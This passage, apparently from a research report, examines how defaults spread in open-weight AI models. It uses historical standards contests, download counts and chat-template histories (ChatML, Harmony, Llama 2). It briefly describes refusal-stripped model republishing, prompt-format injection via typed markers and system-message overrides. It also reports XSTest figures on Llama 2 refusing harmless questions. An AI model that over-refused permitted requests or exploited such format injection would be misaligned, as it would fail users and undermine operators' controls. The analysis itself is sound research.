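| 1984 | 6,042,000 | 20% | 80% |
| 1985 | 3,387,000 | 8% | 92% |

Sony's sales grew for years while its share fell, because most eventual buyers hadn't yet bought a machine. An installed base of a few hundred thousand machines is only a small advantage in a market where tens of millions will soon be sold. The same caution applies to early download figures for AI models.

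Cusumano and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to alliances. Sony began preparing its factory before it approached other companies, so partners had little left to influence. It turned Hitachi away in 1975 and didn't want to build machines for other firms to sell under their own brands. JVC supplied machines to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, signed up most of the large European brands, and let its partners help refine the format. By 1978 the VHS companies had about two-thirds of Japan's production capacity for home recorders.

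Recording time mattered as well. The first Betamax recorded for one hour. The American company RCA had tested its own recorder on 200 customers and concluded that two hours was the minimum. VHS offered two hours from the start, and Sony caught up within five months. RCA then asked Matsushita, JVC's parent company, for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and reached four hours in two months, going ahead even though people at JVC objected that the longer time would spoil the picture.

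VHS was already well ahead of Beta when video rental became popular, although many accounts credit rental for its win. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American VCR owners bought no recorded tapes. Sales and rentals of tapes took off after 1982, when VHS already made up more than 70% of VCR production, and shops then stocked the format that most of their customers had. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won without rental, but rental kept Beta from surviving even as a second format.

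The case is poor evidence for lock-in to an inferior product. Neither format had a lasting advantage in price or features, and although Beta's picture may have been slightly better, buyers had good reason to care about recording time. The case is better evidence about who controls a convention after others adopt it. JVC set the format and won the contest by sharing it, but a partner then changed it against JVC's wishes. According to a teaching case from NYU Stern, JVC also earned little from its investment because it had shared the technology so openly. Open-weight developers share even more openly than JVC did, since many of the people who modify their models never have to contact them.

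### The internet's protocols

In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a committee to write Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules for connecting computers of different makes. Almost everyone with authority supported it. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) lists among its supporters computer manufacturers, European governments and even the US Defense Department, which was paying for the rival internet protocols, TCP/IP. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy computers that used OSI, starting in August 1990.

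OSI's openness slowed it down. Any interested party could join, and every proposal had to pass through four stages. Telephone engineers wanted data to travel along a fixed route, as in a phone call, while computer scientists wanted to send each packet separately. The committee included both designs, which made the standard larger and more complicated. IBM's representatives steered the discussions to suit IBM.

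TCP/IP had fewer designers than OSI, and it had working software. The US defence research agency ARPA paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems. Anyone could implement them for free, whereas companies implementing OSI had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO. *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* traces the internet engineers' best-known slogan to a 1992 remark by David Clark, who rejected "kings, presidents, and voting". By the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the de facto standard. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement for US government agencies to specify OSI.

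TCP/IP had government backing as well as free code, so its success doesn't show that free code alone beats official standards. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. ARPA could do this because it ran the network. The Department of Commerce could only tell agencies what to buy, and OSI was slow to arrive. Working software and control of the network both helped TCP/IP, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects.

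The Internet Protocol is a stronger example of lock-in than QWERTY. By 1992 the internet's leaders knew that the existing version had limits in routing and addressing that its designers had not foreseen. Several of them recommended considering OSI technology as a remedy, and hundreds of engineers revolted and removed those leaders. The engineers defined their own successor, IPv6, in 1996. Russell reports that in 2013 it carried about 1% of internet traffic. People broadly agreed on the defect and had a replacement ready, but a network gained little by switching unless others did too. A chat template is easier to replace because it doesn't have to work with other people's equipment.

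### Do Not Track

Unlike the contests above, Do Not Track was about making companies behave better. It was a short signal that a browser added to its requests to tell websites that the user didn't want to be tracked. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, put the format and the norm in separate documents. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (W3C, 2019) defines how a browser sends the signal. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (W3C, 2019) defines what a website should do on receiving it, as a set of practices to which a site "may claim adherence".

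The format spread to all the major browsers, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The norm of honouring the signal depended on advertising companies, whose compliance was voluntary. eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10* recounts that in February 2012 the members of their main American association, the Digital Advertising Alliance, agreed to honour the signal as long as no browser turned it on by default.

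Three months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Its head of Internet Explorer described the aim as "private by default", in a post quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft's Do Not Track Default in IE 10 May Break Rules*. The alliance replied that an automatic signal expressed the browser maker's choice, not the user's. Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track* reports that the alliance told its members they needn't honour such signals, and that the two bodies that policed the industry's code said they wouldn't penalise anyone for ignoring them. Roy Fielding, one of the format's editors, also objected. His patch, which PPC Land dates to September 2012, made the Apache web server ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10, though the change lasted only about a month.

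The advertisers had a fair point about consent, since a setting the user never touched is weak evidence of what they want. But they also had money at stake, because honouring the signal cost them little while only a few privacy-minded people sent it and would have cost far more once every new Windows computer did. Microsoft dropped the default in April 2015, which removed the consent objection, but W3C still closed the project in January 2019 for lack of deployment. So the default probably hastened the breakdown without being its main cause.

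Without enforcement, the Do Not Track signal could even harm users' privacy. Apple removed it from Safari in 2019, saying that an unusual setting made a browser easier to identify, and Mozilla later removed it from Firefox. The format had spread and lasted for years, but the norm behind it had little effect on what websites did.

### Robots.txt and PICS

Robots.txt has lasted much longer. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, when automated programs called crawlers were overloading small websites. A site owner puts a text file at a fixed address, listing the parts of the site that particular crawlers should avoid. Search engines adopted the convention without any law requiring it, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a formal standard in 2022. Under the standard, the rules are not a form of access authorisation, so a crawler that ignores the file can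 still fetch the pages.

Search engines lost little by obeying robots.txt and gained the cooperation of site owners, who wanted search traffic. A company collecting text to train an AI model may send no visitors back, so it has less to lose by ignoring the file. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, tested compliance by changing the file on websites at their own institution and following 130 self-declared crawlers for 40 days. Crawlers were less likely to obey the stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. The results come from one institution, and disguised crawlers are hard to attribute, so they don't give a compliance rate for the whole web. They do show that a formal standard in use for almost thirty years didn't secure compliance when obeying it went against the interests of crawler operators.

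Some site owners now enforce their preference to keep AI crawlers out by having the crawlers' requests refused. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, so it also makes the choice for site owners who never think about it.

PICS, the Platform for Internet Content Selection, failed at an earlier stage. W3C issued it in 1996 as a format for labels describing a web page's content, so that a filter on a family computer could block some pages. W3C left the label categories to others, so a church, school or company could publish its own rating scheme, and parents could pick the one they trusted. Microsoft built a PICS filter into Internet Explorer.

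Most publishers never labelled their pages, so parents had to either block all unlabelled pages, which removed most of the web, or allow them all, which made the filter nearly useless. W3C replaced PICS with a newer labelling format in 2009. Guard models avoid this problem because they produce the labels themselves, but someone still has to decide whose categories to use, a question PICS left open. PICS also shows that labels can share a format without sharing a list of harms, so guard models could in principle do the same.

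### Where the comparison with model weights fails

Older standards were hard to leave because people had learned one keyboard layout, owned cassettes in one format, or had to connect to other people's network equipment. Model weights, by contrast, are files that anyone can copy perfectly and alter cheaply. A Beta cassette wouldn't play in a VHS machine, but the software that runs a model can convert the same list of messages into ChatML, an early OpenAI chat format, or into another model's template.

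These differences make lock-in less likely, but a norm trained into a model's weights can still spread without anyone but the original developer choosing it, at least among people who leave the weights alone. Do Not Track did nothing until a website decided to honour it, and honouring it brought advertisers no benefit. A trained refusal works in every unmodified copy from the first day, and a developer who picks a model because it writes good code gets its refusals too.

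Removing a model's default safety behaviour is harder to detect than ignoring robots.txt. A website owner can often see in the server's logs that a crawler has ignored the file, and can complain or block the crawler. An altered model on a private computer leaves no such record. Counts of public derivatives miss these copies, so nobody can directly measure how far the norm has weakened.

ARPA could switch off an old protocol in 1983, and Apple could remove Do Not Track from Safari in an update. Free copying also means the developer of an open-weight model has no such control over copies people have already downloaded.

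## Download and derivative counts as evidence of influence

Nobody can count every copy of an open-weight model, so researchers estimate adoption from activity on public websites. They mostly count Hugging Face downloads, derivatives that name the model as their parent, and tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes for customers of the routing service OpenRouter. None of these figures measures whether anybody kept the model's safety defaults.

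### What the figures count

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It counted any request for a model's files as a download, and identified derivatives by the Hugging Face tag that names the model each was built from. It excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that someone had only repackaged for personal computers. OpenRouter provided figures for the ten most-used open models each month.

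*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators, and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per model per day. Its main analysis also excludes downloads of any model more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. For example, the vLLM project's test system downloads OPT-125M.

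That one-year limit is sensible for measuring current popularity, but it hides lock-in, since a company stuck on a two-year-old model disappears from the data. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* includes an analysis without the limit, but old models for classifying text and images then take up far too much of the total. Download records also don't show whether a download came from a person who is stuck on an old model or from a script that nobody switched off.

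| Measure | What inflates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Automated tests and repeated fetching | Copies made inside a company or cloud service; other platforms, such as ModelScope |
| Tagged derivatives | Spam, and people who upload many versions | Private derivatives, and public ones without a tag |
| OpenRouter tokens | Very long requests from automated software | Models that people run themselves or rent elsewhere; in Lambert and Brand's data, anything outside the monthly top ten |

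A health app with a million users might account for a single download of the model it runs on. A count of derivatives gives the same weight to one that six people downloaded as to one that six million downloaded.

Download counts from the same website can put different developers ahead. Among models less than a year old, Longpre and colleagues attribute 9.6% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 to DeepSeek and 4.6% to Qwen. Qwen is far ahead in Lambert and Brand's data, with 325 million downloads by September 2025, compared with 128 million for DeepSeek by January 2026. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from automated systems that download small Qwen models many times a day. Another part comes from repackaging. The largest share in Longpre and colleagues' figures, 16.4%, belongs to lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models into formats that run more efficiently.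 Together with two similar groups, it accounts for over 22% of recent downloads, and some of those files began as Qwen or DeepSeek models.

Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures correlate strongly and show the same trends. That seems right for the rise of Chinese models, which appears in every dataset, but the correlation is less reliable evidence of which developer is ahead.

### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

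The lead in new derivatives has changed hands twice since 2023, according to Lambert and Brand.

| Developer | Highest monthly share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% (December 2023) | At most 4% |
| Meta (Llama) | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 69% (February 2026) | 69% |

Qwen's share had been 1% in January 2024. Both changes followed strong releases. Meta published Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and Alibaba published Qwen2.5 that September.

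OpenRouter customers moved even faster. Meta's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, counted as zero because no Llama model made the monthly top ten. DeepSeek's share fell from as much as 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January. By then Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model it had released in December.

This is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in to a model family. Unlike the one-time adopters in Arthur's model, people who fine-tune or rent models choose again with every project, and they seem to choose based on quality. In a public ranking based on blind human comparisons, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in July 2025, and by March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

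Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, reports a similar pattern in more recent data from the web-hosting company Vercel, which put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic on models less than two months old. But these teams, like OpenRouter's customers, use a service that makes changing models easy.

However, some evidence suggests that Llama and Google's Gemma remained widely used. From May 2025 to March 2026, each continued to account for about a tenth of new derivatives, even though Meta and Google released few new models. Llama's total downloads also rose from 324 million to 476 million between September 2025 and March 2026.

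Some downloads must come from automated scripts. Derivatives are better evidence, since somebody had to train each one. But a researcher may pick Llama to compare results with earlier papers, or because an old training recipe still works, and neither choice is a mistake. The counts don't record these reasons, so they can't show whether Llama's popularity reflects lock-in. In Arthur's model, several competitors can also survive if the gains from popularity level off.

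Qwen's 69% share could still turn into lock-in. We can test this when another developer releases a clearly better small model, by seeing how many fine-tuners leave Qwen. Even fine-tuners who are locked in to a model family may not keep its defaults. For example, anyone who upgraded from Qwen2.5 to a later Qwen model lost the default system prompt.

### Why small models dominate the counts

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. A small model is cheap to run and fits on an ordinary computer, and programmers often use one to test software that will later run a larger one. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA,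 Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The mean is misleading here because a few people download very large models, while most downloads are of models too small to hold a good conversation.

To compare models of similar size, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-placed model in its size class at the same age:

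RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C<sub>10</sub>(b, t).

The Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by the tenth-highest count in its size class at the same age. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the tenth-placed model had about 500,000 downloads after 30 days. Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8 at that age, or about 2.4 million downloads. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days. Its total is small next to Qwen's, but far ahead of nearly every other model that needs similar hardware.

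Sorting the lifetime totals by size gives a very different impression from the overall ranking. These are the leaders in Lambert and Brand's count of 23 May 2026:

| Parameters | Most-downloaded model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 million |
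| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million |

Four developers each lead at least one class. Lifetime totals favour older models, so the two Llama entries partly reflect their popularity in 2024 and 2025. Still, the claim that Alibaba sets the defaults for open-weight models applies mostly to small models.

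### Whose defaults reach users

Qwen leads in downloads and DeepSeek leads in tokens because people use the two families differently. Many developers can run and fine-tune a small Qwen model on their own hardware. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so most people who want it rent access from a company that hosts it. That company can serve thousands of customers from one download.

The difference persisted into late 2026. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 first, with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week. An earlier version of that model came second with 13 trillion, and no Qwen or Llama model was in the top ten. By then, Chinese models had led OpenRouter's weekly totals for at least 30 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026).

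Token counts are a poor measure of how many people converse with a model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of November's tokens, but only 21% of requests, to agents, which are programs that call a model many times to finish one task. Agents re-read their earlier work at each step, and in October their average request was 86,200 tokens long, compared with 3,500 for a person's. One agent request therefore counts as much in the ranking as about 24 requests from people. Open-weight models rose from 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, but nearly three-quarters of spending still went to closed models. Developers of closed models may well set the defaults for the work that customers value most.

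A large share of downloads and a large share of tokens affect safety defaults differently. Many other developers' models start from Alibaba's post-training, but each fine-tuner can keep or change the refusals. DeepSeek's trained refusals reach many users unchanged, but without the filter on its official service, and the hosting company decides what to add. The effect on users also depends on how much refusals differ between model families, which adoption data can't measure.

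Derivative counts may also overstate how widely refusal behaviour spreads. Many developers publish a pretrained-only version next to the post-trained one, and derivatives of the pretrained version inherit little refusal training. Downloads of the two can be close. The pretrained Llama 3 8B had 42.3 million, and the version trained to follow instructions had 42 million. For Llama 3.1 405B, the pretrained version had over five times as many downloads as the post-trained one. Lambert and Brand report derivatives by developer, so Qwen's 69% includes derivatives of both versions. Third parties also republish versions with the refusals removed, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found that their use depends more on easy availability in a registry such as Ollama's than on the number uploaded.

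### Inside American companies

Much business use doesn't show up in public counts. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that Chinese models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

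IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures would not show their use either. The article also reports that Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name, which became public only when an independent developer recognised the base model.

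The chairmen of the two committees, both Republicans, compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and later spent years removing. DoorDash's evidence supports the comparison only in part. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash had an obvious reason to tell Congress that it could switch.

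The committees attribute the trend to American developers offering no open-weight alternative with the price and performance that customers want, which isn't lock-in either. Lim and Wen (2026), in *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?*, similarly note that the best American models are mostly closed while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open.

The chairmen also write that a renamed model keeps the original's "training and behavior" wherever it is used. Airbnb and Anysphere both changed the models they downloaded, so whether that is true of their products depends on how much of a model's behaviour survives further training. If little survives, the companies that adapted the models set most of the default behaviour their customers see.

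## Code and documentation records of chat formats and system prompts

Developers publish chat templates and system prompts and revise them in public. Records of those changes show who wrote a default, who copied it and how long it lasted, which download counts can't show. OpenAI's ChatML chat format spread through open-weight models and stayed in use after OpenAI stopped documenting it. Meta's cautious system prompt for Llama 2 was the recommended default for only a few weeks.

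### One conversation in three formats

Suppose the health app sends a system message, "Answer in one sentence", and a user message asking how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The table describes the string that each of three templates makes from these messages. The layouts come from PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* documentation, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* and OpenAI's instructions for Harmony, the format its gpt-oss models use.

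| Part of the string | ChatML | Llama 2 | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Nothing extra | A marker for the start of the sequence, then one that opens the user's turn | A system message with the model's identity, the date, the reasoning level and the permitted channels |
| The app's instruction | A start-of-message marker, the word "system", the text, an end-of-message marker | A marker that opens the system text, the text, a marker that closes it | A start marker, the word "developer", a marker that separates this label from the text, the text, an end marker |
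| The user's question | The same two markers around the word "user" and the question | The question, then a marker that closes the user's turn | The same three markers, with the word "user" and the question |
| Cue for the reply | A start-of-message marker and the word "assistant" | None | A start marker and the word "assistant" |

ChatML uses only two markers, and the runtime turns each into a single token that the model has learned to treat as a boundary. The role is an ordinary word, so a developer can add a role without adding a marker. Llama 2's more rigid format puts the system text inside the user's turn and doesn't label the assistant's reply. An end-of-sequence marker closes the reply, and a start-of-sequence marker opens the next exchange.

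*Chat Templates*, from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, explains that Harmony turns the app's system message into a "developer" message. The real system message holds the model's settings. The model must label everything it writes with one of three channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls and the remarks that introduce them, and "final" for the answer.

A model that receives the wrong chat format usually still replies, but less well, so the mistake is hard to notice. Asimov's Addendum reports that Llama 2 scored 53.1% with its template and 46.3% without one.

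### How ChatML outlived its documentation

OpenAI published a description of ChatML in March 2023. Rickard wrote at the time, in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, that the exact syntax mattered less than the principles because the format was still in early development. That August, OpenAI announced that it would no longer document changes. According to Asimov's Addendum, those five months were enough for ChatML to largely become the default for open-weight models, and many still use variations of it.

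Factors other than quality probably helped ChatML spread. When Hugging Face introduced stored chat templates in October 2023, it wrote that none of the many possible formats was obviously the best. It said that picking one standard would have been an excellent idea, but that it was "too late" because important models had already learned different formats. It called ChatML the closest thing to a standard and recommended it for new models where it suited them, mainly because of its flexible roles.

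Hugging Face's software library also helped spread ChatML by using it as the default for any model that had no template of its own and whose family had no built-in one. The library's documentation linked to OpenAI's description of the format until the link broke and Hugging Face deleted it. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, only one early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo let Microsoft's customers write ChatML directly, and the company retired that version from standard deployment in February 2025. Two months later, Alibaba released Qwen3, which uses ChatML's markers.

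This history meets David's modest test for whether a convention depends on its past. Several formats could have prevailed, and ChatML led largely because of OpenAI's prominence and timing, neither of which relates to safety. But the history isn't evidence of lock-in, because nobody has shown that developers who use ChatML want a different format and can't feasibly switch.

The library's built-in templates also caused errors. A derivative trained on one format could silently receive another because it belonged to the same family. Hugging Face's developers attached a warning to the templates, preserved in *Refactor default chat template warnings*, that calls the practice "very error-prone". They removed the templates in version 4.44 in 2024, according to NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.44.0*. The user antonpolishko then reported in *No chat_template is present in tokenizer_config.json* that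 a model without a stored template no longer worked in vLLM, which was inconvenient but better than having the model perform badly without an error message.

### Why stored templates work as converters

A stored template is a small program in a language called Jinja. It is kept with the model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. If the operator replaces the model, the new model's files include their own template, so the app can keep sending the same list of messages.

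Without a common message list, every tool would need separate code for every format, so twenty tools and thirty formats could require 20 × 30 = 600 pieces of code. With the list, each tool only has to produce it and each model only has to supply one template, which makes 20 + 30 = 50. This kind of converter should weaken lock-in, and the record mostly supports this. Asimov's Addendum found that the interface apps use had largely settled on OpenAI's design, with hundreds of templates underneath.

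Meta has changed its chat format several times. Its documentation gives one layout for Llama 2, another for Code Llama 70B, which labels each message with its source, and a third for Llama 3, which puts the role between two header markers. Llama 4 kept Llama 3's layout but renamed the markers. Llama took the lead in new derivatives in 2024 despite Llama 3's new markers.

If any part of the system is locked in, it is more likely to be the message list. Asimov's Addendum quotes a former OpenAI employee saying that "chat runs really deep" in the code built since ChatGPT. OpenAI now recommends a newer interface, the Responses API, for gpt-oss, because the model can use tools partway through its reasoning. vLLM supports both interfaces. Its guide describes the older one as familiar but without the built-in tools, and lists gaps in vLLM's support for the newer one. Those gaps could be the start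 of lock-in, or the surrounding software may not have caught up with the new interface yet.

Hugging Face considered a simpler design, in which a developer would specify only the text before and after each role's messages, but it was too inflexible for several models. A template that is a full program can handle those models, but it can also add content, such as the default system prompt in the Qwen2 template that Hugging Face's documentation reproduces. An operator who thinks of the template as formatting may not realise that it also contains an instruction.

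The person who wrote that instruction does not necessarily work for the model's developer. In *Update for correct tool use system prompt*, ricklamers questioned the Llama 3.1 template in a discussion of whether the list of available tools should go in the system prompt or, as the template had it, in a user message. A Hugging Face developer replied that he had written the template. A change history reproduced by Palo Alto Networks also lists him among the people credited with preparing Google's Gemma 4 for release. Anyone can propose a template for someone else's model, and Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* include a function that copies one model's template to another. A few people who maintain shared tools can therefore influence the defaults of several competing developers.

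### What still doesn't translate

The template only handles the text that goes into a model. A separate parser, usually part of the runtime, splits the model's output into reasoning, tool calls and the answer. Much of the remaining incompatibility comes from this parsing.

Chat formats differ most clearly in how models write tool calls. Llama 4's documentation describes two formats, one resembling Python code and one in JSON, a common data format. Recent Qwen models were trained to write tool calls in an XML-style format, although many apps and agent frameworks expect JSON. An operator who runs Qwen 3.8 in vLLM has to name the right parser, and the name depends on the vLLM version and the call format. gpt-oss needs a different parser.

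*Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8 (v22.3)*, an August 2026 page by scchow, distributes an unofficial replacement for Alibaba's Qwen templates. According to the page, the official Qwen 3.8 template crashes when it receives tool arguments as JSON text, and also when an app turns reasoning off. The page also says the template sets reasoning to the highest level by default, which can use up the whole token allowance before the model writes an answer. The people who wrote the replacement have an interest in making the original look bad, and they published no test to support their claim of an 80% failure rate in one situation. Still, the fact that the replacement has reached version 22 suggests that the official templates do have problems.

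Reasoning markers differ too. Qwen models enclose their reasoning in plain-text tags, gpt-oss uses channels, and Anthropic's interface puts reasoning in a separate field. The replacement template has code for several of these conventions. scchow advises operators using llama.cpp to turn on an option that moves Qwen's reasoning into a separate field, because otherwise the reasoning can end up in the visible answer and interrupt a tool call.

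A runtime caches its calculations for text it has already processed, but it can reuse them only if the new string begins in exactly the same way. Harmony puts the reasoning level in the system message at the start, so if a developer changes that level 120,000 tokens into a conversation, the runtime has to process everything again. OpenAI and Anthropic charge as little as a tenth of the normal price for cached text, so the change can make that input ten times as expensive. Editing a safety instruction in the system message has the same effect, which gives developers some reason not to change it mid-conversation.

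Removing old reasoning also changes the string. Qwen3's template strips most reasoning from before the user's latest message, and vLLM's *harmony utils* remove gpt-oss's earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer. The unofficial Qwen template keeps all of it by default to protect the cache. Two companies can therefore run the same weights but give the model different amounts of its earlier reasoning.

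Even a correct template can behave differently in another runtime. Jinja was designed for Python, while llama.cpp uses its own C++ implementation. According to scchow, some Python features crash there, and one text-replacement command can delete an entire message without warning the developer. That message could contain the health app's instruction to mention a crisis line.

Google's change history for Gemma 4 shows at least three rounds of template fixes after release, mostly to tool calls. Users get these fixes only if they download the new file or use a runtime that downloads it for them.

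### Whether anyone else uses Harmony

Runtimes supported Harmony quickly because gpt-oss doesn't work properly without it. Hugging Face, Ollama and vLLM apply the format automatically, according to *Harmony*, a summary of OpenAI's instructions. For requests through the newer interface, vLLM uses OpenAI's code to write the input and read the output.

Other model developers have apparently not adopted Harmony. Major Qwen and Gemma releases in the year after it appeared still used their own conventions.

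| Model | Year | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Meta's own, with the system text inside the user's turn |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Meta's second main format, with the role between two header markers |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | ChatML |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | ChatML plus tags around the reasoning |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | Llama 3's layout with renamed markers |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | Harmony |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Google's own turn markers |

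ChatML spread before stored templates existed, when copying a known format saved everyone work. By the time Harmony arrived, runtimes could already translate the message list into almost any format, so a rival developer had little to gain from copying OpenAI's and would have had to train its models on the new layout. We would therefore expect Harmony's limited spread even if developers didn't think it was a worse format.

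### Safety choices inside a format

Harmony's most important safety feature is the ranking that lets a hosting company and an app developer each set limits. *ChatML vs Harmony* gives the order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A host's rule against doses above those in the package leaflet would therefore outrank a health app's instructions.

The last version of ChatML that OpenAI documented did not rank roles by authority. Developers can still add a role called "developer" to it, but a model won't give that role's messages priority unless it has learned to. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow a ranking of roles, yet users could still sometimes override a system message.

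Conversion can also remove some of the ranking. scchow's template joins any system and developer messages at the start of a conversation into one system message. This prevents crashes, and Qwen has no separate developer rank to preserve. But an operator who moved the health app from gpt-oss to Qwen would lose the distinction between the host's rule and the developer's preferences, even though the app's code would look the same. By contrast, Llama 3.1's template gave the list of tools only the rank of a user message.

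Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model can also write the system message, which Harmony ranks above all others. The ranking protects a hosting company's instructions from being overridden by its customers, but it doesn't stop the company from going against what OpenAI intended.

A format also affects whether users see the model's reasoning. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI advises developers not to show users unfiltered reasoning, because it may contain material that the final answer would leave out. Harmony's channels make the reasoning easy to separate from the answer, but software outside the model has to do it. vLLM's older interface returns the reasoning with the answer unless the request turns this off, and the app decides what to display. A health app that displays unfiltered reasoning could decline to state a lethal dose in its answer but show the number in the reasoning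 above it.

Users can sometimes interfere with the chat format through their messages. Meta warned in 2023 that its example scripts for Llama 2 let people type the format's own markers into a message, so the model might treat part of a question as a system instruction. Meta changed the scripts to remove such text and advised developers to do the same. The unofficial Qwen template deliberately lets anyone turn reasoning on or off by typing a tag in the chat. This is convenient on a personal computer, but on a public service it would let every user change a setting that the operator may want to control.

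### Meta's system prompt for Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a default system prompt that was mostly about safety. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reproduces it in full. The model was to be "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant", avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content", and keep its replies "socially unbiased and positive in nature".

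Users complained almost at once. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, reported that the model refused to explain how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to "kill" (stop) a computer process. In the forum thread *Chat prompt format?*, a user wrote that the model would take any excuse to refuse, and tried deleting the safety wording from the prompt.

Meta had measured false refusals before the release. *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the models, reports a rate of about 0.05% on ordinary requests, which the blog post *Llama We Doing This Again?* called clearly false. The paper also reports a much higher rate, up to 27% according to Interconnects, on borderline requests, which are harmless but contain words like "bomb". Both figures can be right because they come from different sets of questions. People trying out a new model probably asked more borderline questions than Meta's ordinary test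 set contained.

It wasn't clear whether the refusals came from the prompt or the weights. Interconnects suggested that Meta may have trained the model too long on human preferences, but also raised the prompt as a possible cause. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 similar questions that a model should refuse. They gave all of them to the largest Llama 2 chat model, with and without Meta's prompt, and read the responses themselves.

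| Llama 2 70B | With Meta's prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe questions fully refused | 38% | 14% |
| Safe questions partly refused | 21.6% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe questions fully refused | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| Unsafe questions partly refused | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Removing the system prompt roughly halved the share of safe questions that the model refused in full or in part, from 59.6% to 29.6%. The remaining refusals came from the model's weights. One group of 25 questions used alarming words in a safe setting, such as a sport, a film or a video game. The model fully refused 24 of them with the system prompt and 15 without it.

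The prompt appears to have improved safety very little, since neither version fully answered any unsafe question. But the questions were short, direct and in English, so the results can't show how much the prompt helped against jailbreaks or in long conversations.

In August 2023, about three weeks after the release, Meta recommended that the system prompt no longer be the default. It kept the text as an example and told developers to continue using safety classifiers. Röttger and colleagues attribute the change to an early version of their study and to other criticism.

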